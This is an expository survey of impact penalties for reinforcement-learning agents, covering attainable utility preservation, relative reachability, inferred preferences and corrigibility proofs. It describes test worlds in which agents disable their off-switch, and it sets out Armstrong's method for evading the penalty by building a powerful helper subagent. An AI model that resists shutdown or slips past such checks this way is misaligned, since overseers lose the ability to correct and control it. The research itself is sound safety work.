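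Medicine has a similar problem, since leaving a patient untreated may be the most harmful option. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare each action with a *reference action* that people choose in advance, such as the milder treatment. An action harms a person if its outcome for that person is worse than the outcome of the reference action would have been. The *harm rate* of action $a$ for people in condition $x$ is the share it harms relative to the reference action $a'$:

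$$\text{HR}(x; a, a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big)$$

Here $Y(a)$ is the outcome under action $a$. The agent maximises the outcome minus $\beta$ times the harm rate. In one illustration, four patients each have two rounds of treatment. Surgery in both rounds gives the best total outcome, 30, but it is worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

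Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so the harm rate depends on an assumption about how the two are correlated. Li and colleagues tried three values for the correlation on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. Across all the settings they tested, their method lowered the harm rate to between 0.07 and 0.13, but also lowered the average outcome by 6 to 19 per cent. The method detects harm to individuals that doesn't show in an average. It would not prevent side effects such as a broken vase, because it considers only the outcome that the designers chose to measure.

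A baseline can also serve to judge an agent instead of restraining it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ as how well things would go, by the designers' true objective, if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on as before. Anything below this value is detrimental, but that includes a single broken vase. To measure how bad an outcome is, they add an *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

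$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In their example, the world is a position on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, and people have already moved it close to the square they like best. The baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to people's wishes is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best. An agent whose performance is 7.7 has undone about 1 per cent of the benefit, and one at 3.9 has undone half.

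Marklund and colleagues give a more intuitive example from the building game Minecraft, where blocks arranged at random would almost certainly contain nothing of the city a player had built. Because their baseline includes continued human activity, it avoids the problem of the driver who lets go of the wheel. But calculating it requires the true objective, so theorists can use it for comparison but a robot could not compute it as a penalty.

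### Reading preferences from the state of a room

The starting state can also be evidence of what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

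Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of all crossings, and someone who did care would break it on 2 per cent. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the odds that the person cares roughly double, and if it is still intact after ten, they are more than 800 times what they were at the start.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for whole reward functions. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for $T$ steps, usually choosing well when the choice matters to her and almost at random when it doesn't. For each candidate reward function $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

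$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It finds the reward function that makes the present state most probable, taking a prior into account, and adds that function to the task reward the designers wrote.

Shah and colleagues compared inferring preferences with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on any deviation from the starting state. All three methods protected a vase on the robot's route. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot with the simple penalty broke the train at once to keep it in place, which is a clear case of interference. The robot that inferred preferences left the train alone because the train's position gave no information about what Alice wanted.

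The inferred reward also covered things the robot should do. In one room, Alice had been collecting apples in a basket, and the robot continued collecting them without any task reward. In another, the train would stop unless someone replaced its battery, and the robot replaced it. Neither penalty could make the robot replace the battery when the task reward was only for reaching a door, because using up a battery counts as a side effect. However, Shah and colleagues noted that a robot might perform a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice sets.

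The method failed when a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it, whereas both penalties protected it. The robot did spare the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of the possible routes passed the vase. Shah and colleagues gave a more serious example: people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but the method would not infer that they want it, because they did not put it there. The algorithm also needs a known model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases.

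Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it relies on the starting state. The toy train is evidence against this, but only for a change that keeps reversing itself, not for a permanent one such as someone eating sushi.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The other way to account for what people want is to consider what they might want next. Krakovna and colleagues did this in 2020 with a reward based on unknown future tasks. They gave every possible goal state the same probability, but suggested learning the probabilities from people.

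Without a baseline, this reward causes interference. Suppose the sushi is on the belt and the agent can either let the person eat it or keep it there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping it there earns more unless future tasks that need an empty belt are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need the sushi, so if the two are equally likely, the agent stops the person from eating it.

The remedy is to give the agent no extra reward for doing better on a future task than it could have done after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Under that policy the person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent gets no reward for tasks that require it and has no reason to save it.

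This work also precisely defined an incentive to interfere. An extra reward creates this incentive if, when the task reward is zero, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their filtered reward creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

They then counted how often fully trained agents interfered or caused side effects in each episode. In Coins, a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the agent can collect the coins faster by pushing the boxes into places where it cannot recover them.

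| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vase here stands on the shortest path to the goal, not on a belt. When a neural network estimated the reward, the baseline still reduced interference, from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. But side effects returned, at 0.12 per episode in Vase, 0.22 in Box and 0.53 in Coins.

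The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not knock over the vase itself on the other nine. A baseline averaged over all ten doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the agent has to know which one it is in. In a simulation, the designers can run the baseline with the same random numbers as the actual episode. Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do the equivalent in the real world.

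## Attainable utility preservation

While relative reachability counts the states an agent can still reach, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures how well the agent could still do at a set of other goals. The *attainable utility* of a goal is the most reward the agent could still collect for it from its current state. Alex Turner proposed the method in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) simplified and tested it in *Conservative Agency*.

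The argument for attainable utility preservation starts from the premise that designers will probably get the reward function wrong and want to correct it. A correction only helps if the agent can still achieve the right goal by then. Nobody can write down the right goal in advance, but the same damage tends to set back many goals at once. In a factory, spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not on its list.

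### The penalty

The designers choose some *auxiliary* goals, each with its own reward function $R_i$, and the agent learns Q-values for each of them. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total change in these Q-values, compared with doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the no-op, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. Q-values can be large or small depending on the units of the reward, so the penalty is only meaningful relative to some scale. Turner and colleagues divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

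$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The full reward is then

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

Suppose a crate stands between a robot and the square it has to reach. The robot has two auxiliary goals, and its Q-values for them are (10, 10) if it does nothing. Shoving the crate into a corner, where it will stay, lowers the first Q-value to 4, while taking a detour lowers it to 9.5. The scale is $10 + 10 = 20$, and $\lambda$ is 0.67.

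| Action | Auxiliary Q-values | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shove the crate | (4, 10) | 6 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Take the detour | (9.5, 10) | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The robot loses twelve times as much by shoving the crate as by taking the detour. With a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step delay lowers the value of the task reward by less than 1 per cent, so the robot goes round.

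Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the scaled penalty stays the same. Adding a fixed bonus to every step raises the scale but not the penalty, so the scaled penalty shrinks. If the bonus raised all the Q-values by 10, the robot would lose only 0.10 for shoving the crate. Designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for a mild action instead, which in the 2018 version was making one paperclip.

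### Why a high weight stops the agent from finishing

In the 2019 experiments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that, so all the auxiliary Q-values fall to zero. In the example, they go from (10, 10) to (0, 0), which makes the penalty 20. The scale is also 20, so the ratio of penalty to scale is 1, as it would be for any other set of auxiliary goals. The task reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$.

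With $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent gets 0.33 for finishing. Before discounting, its total reward is 0.13 if it shoved the crate and 0.31 if it took the detour. With $\lambda = 1.2$, it would get $-0.2$ for finishing. Doing nothing always earns 0, so an agent with $\lambda > 1$ never finishes.

This gives designers a known starting point for lowering the weight. Turner and colleagues found that side effects returned when the weight was very small. However, the limit of 1 applies only when the task reward is 1 and success ends the episode.

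### Gains as well as losses

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though nobody would object if an agent became better at pursuing the right goal. It does so because a penalty on losses alone does not protect the off-switch. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, and its auxiliary Q-values will be (0, 0) if it does nothing and (10, 10) if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is zero if only losses count, but 20 under AUP.

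Turner and colleagues argued that the agent must remain able to pursue the right goal and that people must remain able to give it that goal, which they can't do if it hides or disables its off switch. The same formula favours whatever would have happened by default. It therefore also penalises an agent for switching itself off when nobody else was going to, because its Q-values then fall from 10 to 0.

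But the penalty applies to useful gains in ability as well as dangerous ones. For example, it can penalise a robot for clearing a blocked corridor, because the robot can then do more. DeepMind's summary of this research, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, notes that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone does.

### Five small worlds

The 2019 study used five small grids, in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each was designed to catch one kind of bad behaviour:

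- In *Options*, the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In *Damage*, a person paces across the agent's path, and disappears if the agent bumps into them.
- In *Correction*, the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
- *Offset* repeats the test with the vase on the conveyor belt.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it.

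The researchers created each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. They used 30 such goals by default. The agents learned for 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. The full version compares inaction rollouts up to the ninth step, which requires a model of how the world works. A model-free version learns by trial and error and compares a single step.

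| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Model-free AUP | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
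| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

In Correction, the agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so passing means leaving the switch alone and failing the task.

The model-free version fails there because its Q-values assume that the agent acts as well as possible after its first step, which for most auxiliary goals means disabling the switch on the second. The agent therefore compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it. Turner and colleagues worked this out for an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running. With a discount factor of 0.996, running forever has a value of $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. A comparison with being switched off would give a penalty of about 250, but the single-step comparison gives 1.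 The full version detects the difference because in its baseline rollout the agent keeps waiting, and somebody switches it off.

Relative reachability's two failures do not show that attainable utility is the better measure, because the researchers tested relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone. AUP also failed with either of those features, and the researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. AUP's clearer advantage is that it takes less computation, because it needs a few sets of Q-values instead of a reachability value for every pair of states.

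In Options, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if goals were unrelated, one would have to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", so they concluded that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. But in a grid this small, a crate in a corner rules out a large share of all the states, so almost any random goal would be affected. Turner considers this explanation in *Attainable Utility Preservation* and predicts that, if random goals work by covering the states, a world with vastly more states should need vastly more goals.

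### SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its number of living neighbours determines whether it is alive at the next step. A small disturbance can spread chaotically. Its creators, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds.

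The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which the reward function ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

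In their 2020 study, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the screen. They then trained a neural network to compress each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, and then learned the task with the penalty. The researchers raised the penalty weight gradually, because a heavy penalty at the start would have taught the agent to stand still.

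They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

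Even in a world with billions of states, the agent therefore did not need many random goals. Turner's explanation is that any large change to the world changes how well the agent can achieve many goals, so measuring a single goal is usually enough to detect it. The higher rewards are harder to explain. Turner and colleagues guessed that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, but they did not test this.

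The 28 per cent comes from the only task on which the researchers had tuned their settings. In two of the tasks, agents penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value caused fewer side effects than AUP agents, but earned less reward. This cruder penalty worked well there because little moved except the agent. When yellow cells appeared at random, agents trained with it usually earned no reward.

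AUP's advantage was also smaller in new levels. The main tests used levels on which the agent had trained. In a separate test on the easiest building task, AUP roughly halved the side-effect score, from 4.25 to 2.19, when there were eight levels. When every episode took place in a new level, the best setting lowered the score from 5.04 to 3.93, and the agent earned about a fifth less reward. Compressing the screen less, to 16 numbers, gave almost the same side-effect score with no loss of reward.

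The agent did worse at its task with more auxiliary goals, earning 30.9 points with one, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised the researchers, because extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grids without harming performance. The kind of goal also mattered. When the researchers replaced the trained compression with a random weighting of the pixels, AUP cut side effects by 48 per cent in the worlds with yellow cells but made no difference when the task was to remove red ones. The trained compression is random in the sense that nobody chose it for the task, but it reflects what tends to vary on the screen.

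One advantage over a plain penalty on change follows from the mathematics. If the agent can get from one state to another and back again, taking at most $k$ steps each way, then its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by no more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back in three steps changes this value by at most 2.9. An irreversible change could alter it by as much as 33.3. The agent can therefore move crates out of its way with little penalty.

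The SafeLife agent compared single steps, as did the model-free version that disabled its off-switch. None of the four SafeLife tasks had an off-switch, so they could not test whether this agent would disable one too.

### A limit on power

Turner came to see the penalty mainly as a limit on *power*, defined as an agent's average ability to achieve goals. A change in power is a change in the average of the attainable utilities. The AUP penalty, when it averages over many random goals, is the average size of the changes, which is never smaller:

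$$\mathbb{E}_R\big|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\ge\; \big|\mathbb{E}_R[Q_R(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_R[Q_R(s,\varnothing)]\big|$$

Suppose an agent's power is measured as the average of two auxiliary Q-values. An action that changes them from (10, 10) to (14, 14) increases power and receives a penalty. An action that changes them to (14, 6) leaves power the same but still receives a penalty. So an agent with enough auxiliary goals cannot gain or lose much power without a penalty, but it may also receive one for changes that don't affect its power.

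This interpretation rests on Turner's conjecture that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an agent reason to gain power. If that is right, an agent that doesn't gain power will not cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value.

A capable agent might still find a way to become much better at its own goal without changing its prospects for the auxiliary ones. Turner therefore proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal $R$:

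$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s_a$ is the state after the action, $s_\varnothing$ is the state after doing nothing, and $V_R$ is the best return the agent could get for its own goal. The formula leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward without penalty as long as it doesn't increase its ability to earn reward later. It also ignores losses of that ability, because a modest plan often involves them.

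The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step. Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent in a state worth 10, the best available action leads to one worth 12, and a modest action leads to one worth 10.2. If there is no immediate reward and almost no discounting, the penalty is about $\lambda$ for the best action and $0.1\lambda$ for the modest one. If the best action led to a state worth only 10.002, its penalty would still be about $\lambda$. This scaling matters for an agent so capable that no single step changes its prospects much.

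In Correction, this version left the off-switch alone at any weight above 0.125. Model-free AUP needed a weight above 1 to do the same, and at such weights it would never finish a task. But Turner accepted that an agent might escape the new penalty by building a helper. In the 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner wrote that none of this work reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

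### Random goals and human goals

The 2019 and 2020 studies measured side effects that the researchers had chosen in advance. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested the underlying claim more directly. An agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true goal, then learned the goal and pursued it as well as possible. Its score counted everything it earned for the true goal, before and after learning it. The researchers compared an AUP agent with one that had no penalty, using 1,000 new random goals in each of two worlds.

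In Options, AUP scored higher on 78 per cent of the goals, by an average of 15.6 points, where the highest possible score is 250. In Damage, it scored higher on 49 per cent, with an average advantage of 1.2 points and a median advantage of almost zero. Turner and colleagues did not know why the two worlds differed.

They also wrote a goal by hand for each world, which rewarded the agent for reaching its destination and penalised it for the side effect. AUP beat the other agent on this goal by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When they reversed the goal, so that the agent should cause the side effect and avoid the destination, AUP did only 2 points worse in Options and 20 in Damage, because it had kept its ability to pursue both a goal and its opposite.

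The Damage results are evidence against treating random goals as substitutes for human ones. Running into a person is disastrous under the handwritten goal but makes almost no difference to a typical random goal. The penalty did stop the agent from running into the person, but it could not distinguish this change from less important changes of the same size. The test was also favourable, because the researchers drew the 1,000 goals in the same way as the auxiliary goals.

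The 2022 study also derived what an agent in this position should do. If it has a fixed probability $p$ of learning the true goal at each step, its best policy until then is the one that maximises the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The averages are over all the goals that the agent thinks possible. Suppose one state has an average immediate reward of 0.9 and an average attainable utility of 60, and another has 0.5 and 100. When $p$ is 0.1, the second state is better, by 10.45 to 6.81. When $p$ is 0.001, the first is better, by 0.96 to 0.60. An agent that expects a correction soon should keep its options open.

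This supports the general idea behind AUP but not its exact formula, because the derived reward favours gains in ability, while AUP penalises them. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent that maximised its own power might prevent people from correcting it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the correction always arrives. They did not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as the solution, and they called the choice between counting losses and counting all changes "more of an art than a science".

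AUP penalises changes in the agent's abilities as a proxy for changes in what people can achieve. In 2018, Turner considered measuring people's abilities directly but judged this too complicated. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to care for others, identifies a limitation of AUP, which is that it protects the agent's own options. The paper instead first tests actions for harm to the recipient of care, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only among those that pass. In a 2021 note, Turner expected AUP to work best for a robot that physically handles nearby objects, because damage to them affects what the robot can do. A program whose actions affect people far away may cause damage that never appears in its auxiliary Q-values.

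Designers can choose more relevant auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could first train an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and then use what it had learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would be penalised for breaking a vase or damaging the widget machine, without anyone having to list these accidents. But people would have to decide which abilities matter, and Lindner and colleagues list this need to specify future tasks as one of AUP's unsolved problems.

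### AUP in theories of corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP as one of five goals for a *corrigible* agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid impact (the AUP goal), and do its task.

The agent in this theory does not know the exact state of the world, so it works with probabilities. Let $b$ be its beliefs before an action and $b'$ its beliefs afterwards. For $k$ auxiliary utilities $u_i$, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

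$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \right|$$

Suppose one utility is 1 if the off-switch works and another is 1 if the power supply is intact. An action that lowers the probability of a working switch from 0.99 to 0.59 and doesn't affect the power supply has a penalty of $0.4/2 = 0.2$. This version rates the states themselves. For the penalty to measure what the agent could still achieve, the designers must build that into the utilities, as Nayebi does for the off-switch.

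Nayebi sums the five goals with weights far enough apart that a lower goal can never outweigh a higher one. If the task is worth between $-1$ and 1, and the smallest impact to be ruled out is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. In ordinary AUP, by contrast, a large enough task reward can outweigh any amount of impact.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, such an agent always waits for a person's approval, leaves the off-switch working and tells the truth. The impact term contributes little to this result, because the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off, and the first goal already makes it wait. The term matters more in the many-round version, where the agent can choose between many actions. Nayebi proves an upper limit for this version on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The limit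 depends on how accurately the agent has learned each of the five goals.

Achieving that accuracy is the main practical difficulty. Nayebi says that current methods for estimating the impact term work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that agents which use tools for hours will need richer training data. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies similar obstacles in the original AUP, which requires Q-values for every auxiliary goal and has no principled way to set $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. Its own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the Q-values with other scores and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs.

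## How an agent can score low impact and still do harm

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's work on impact measures, but doubted that the research would bring "much concrete progress" on the core problems of aligning AI with human values. Turner then asked readers of the forum LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Much of the case against impact penalties comes from their answers, a survey of open problems by Lindner and colleagues, and a 2020 argument by Armstrong.

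Some of these objections defeat only a particular formula, which designers could replace. Others defeat a particular use, such as relying on a penalty to contain a very capable AI. An objection could defeat the whole approach only if it held for every formula and every use. The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some critics fault impact penalties for failing at something nobody meant them to do.

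### Helper agents

AUP limits what an agent is able to do. Armstrong objects that the agent can build a second agent, whose abilities AUP does not count as the first agent's.

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), Armstrong imagines a robot in a very long corridor. It earns its task reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which a robot can reach only by teleporting.

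With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring the time the jump takes, the robot's attainable utility for the red button is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ when it is two moves from the nearest teleporter. The value is 0.9 at one move and 0.73 at three. Under a heavy penalty for any change in this value, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and never gains the power to jump.

Now suppose there are spare parts beside the robot. It builds a helper without leaving its square, so its own quickest route to the red button stays the same and its attainable utility remains 0.81. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, which carries no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper uses a teleporter to reach the blue button. Armstrong calculates that this is worthwhile if walking to the button would take three turns longer than building the helper.

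The builder has to give up control of the helper, because if it could order the helper to the red button, its own attainable utility would rise. Flo, who summarised the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked why the penalty would not restrain the helper as well. Armstrong replied that the helper has the same goal as the builder, including the penalty, but the penalty still depends on the builder's abilities, not the helper's. The helper can become very powerful, and help or hinder the builder just enough to keep the builder's abilities unchanged.

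The stepwise inaction baseline is the most vulnerable, because once the helper exists, the builder can stay idle and the baseline finds no difference between what the builder does and inaction. Inaction rollouts partly solve this by including what the helper does while the builder is idle, so a measure of the world's state can count the helper's damage in advance. But AUP measures only what the builder could achieve at the end of each rollout, and the helper can keep that constant.

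The inaction baseline is less vulnerable to helpers, because nobody builds one in the world it describes. In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. Relative reachability penalises lost options, so it still works with this baseline. So does the "twenty billion questions" method, which compares states of the world regardless of who changed them. AUP loses most of its effect, because it was meant to limit the agent's power.

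Turner called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", but thought that designers should be able to define an agent's own power without first defining human values. One attempt was the version of AUP that penalises an agent for becoming better at its own goal, because a powerful helper improves the builder's prospects of achieving that goal. A capable builder could avoid this penalty too, by programming the helper to wait one turn if completed on time and to start at once if completed a turn late. The helper then starts at the same moment whether the builder works or pauses, so the penalty for working is zero.

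Designers could instead count the helper's abilities as the builder's, but they would need to define a helper. Armstrong pointed out that a rolling boulder might do the helper's job, and the idea of ability hardly applies to a boulder.

An agent capable enough to build a helper can get around formulas that limit only the agent's own abilities. Measures that compare the world's state with an inaction baseline don't have this weakness, although that baseline has other problems with offsetting and unsafe defaults.

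### Small effects that add up

Suppose an agent earns 3 points for each tree it fells and loses 2 for the impact. It will fell every tree in a forest of 1,000, because each one earns it a net 1 point. A limit of ten trees a day only spreads the felling over 100 days, whereas a limit of 50 in total would save the other 950. Designers can therefore control how much a single agent's small impacts add up by limiting its total impact.

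Impact penalties make it harder to prevent harm when many agents cause it together. For example, 1,000 agents might pump water from a lake, each for a different owner, and the fish die if at least 900 of them pump. With an inaction baseline, each agent's penalty depends on how the lake differs from how it would be if that agent alone had done nothing. The other 999 would still have pumped and killed the fish, so each agent's penalty for the deaths is zero, however heavily impact is weighted.

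Armstrong and Levinstein's suggested patch, making each AI indifferent to the others, does not help here. An agent that considers only the case in which the others are off will calculate that one pump leaves the fish alive. Comparing the lake with one from which nobody pumps would reveal the damage, but the owners would have to agree on that baseline and on how to divide the penalty.

Turner's own list of *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* includes Paul Christiano's example of harm that accumulates more slowly. In his scenario, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, and people depend on AI to cope until they can no longer choose their future. Christiano asked in what sense this outcome has a higher "objective impact" than the one people want, since AI transforms the world in both. A limit on impact strict enough to prevent this loss of control might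 also prevent AI from helping people negotiate agreements or improve institutions.

Christiano saw a use for low impact in a world that had decided against radical change and feared causing it by accident, but he thought such a world quite unlikely. These arguments show that a separate penalty for each agent cannot keep a whole society safe, but they don't rule out using such a penalty to keep a robot from wrecking a room.

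### Remote consequences

Any computer that does something important gives off heat, which moves the air and eventually changes the weather. The computer's work also changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. Daniel Filan raised this in the LessWrong discussion, and Krakovna added that, taken literally, it means no action is low-impact. A measure fine enough to include these consequences would penalise everything the agent does, but a measure coarse enough to exclude them might also exclude real harm.

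Lindner and colleagues expect the most trouble where the world is very sensitive to *typical* actions, those an agent needs for most tasks, such as moving. Sensitivity to an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the agent rarely needs it. If every movement brings a large penalty, designers have to lower the penalty's weight before the agent will move. That may also permit harm, because harm may be penalised no more than moving.

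One suggestion is to compare probabilities instead of two exact courses of events, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. A robot's step may determine whether it rains on a certain day next month, but if the chance of rain is 30 per cent whether or not the robot takes that step, the robot receives no penalty.

On AXRP, Filan contrasted a butterfly that happens to change the weather with someone who deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city. If an AI raises the probability of such a hurricane from 1 to 90 per cent, the difference is 0.89. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that used this idea.

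Krakovna worried that an agent with no penalty for butterfly effects might cause them on purpose. The danger is greatest if the penalty is calculated from poorer predictions than the agent uses to plan. An agent that can aim a butterfly effect can also predict it, so a penalty based on the agent's own predictions would include it. The easiest solution Krakovna saw was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would make the agent somewhat less useful. Lindner and colleagues advise against such restrictions, because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

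Coarse measures have different weaknesses. Krakovna noted that an agent that can't perceive air molecules will ignore their positions, as people do, but some gases that people can't perceive are poisonous. Chaotic effects can also show up in a coarse description, for instance as a change in the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein admitted that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set every variable on their list to any value. The list therefore has to deter the AI before it gains that much control.

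Krakovna was more hopeful about measures based on which options remain available. Nobody can return the air to its earlier state, but people can still have an intact vase wherever the molecules end up. These measures work only if their auxiliary goals concern things like vases rather than the positions of molecules. The objection therefore rules out exact comparisons between worlds, but not every coarser measure.

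### Good consequences

Suppose a medical AI gets 10 points for curing a patient who would otherwise die, and the patient then lives for another 20 years. Each of those years differs from the inaction baseline. If the penalty is $\beta$ per year, the cure is worth $10 - 20\beta$, so the AI lets the patient die when $\beta$ is above 0.5. The total penalty grows with each year of life the cure adds, so for a child with 70 years ahead, the AI withholds the cure when $\beta$ is above 0.14.

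The penalty also discourages benefits that nobody planned. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while doing its ordinary work, discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty gives the agent a reason not to remove it, even though it obviously should.

Armstrong and Levinstein devised an exemption for benefits that designers can recognise. In their stock-tip example, the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, somebody announces it. The penalty compares only worlds in which that announcement occurs, so it compares a good choice by the AI with a lucky random one. Investors get rich in both cases, so the penalty doesn't count their wealth.

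For the medical AI, the corresponding comparison would be with a patient who recovered unaided and then lived just as long. This comparison isn't possible if nobody recovers from the disease. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the lucky outcome to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, because otherwise the penalty would compare the AI's behaviour with a very strange world.

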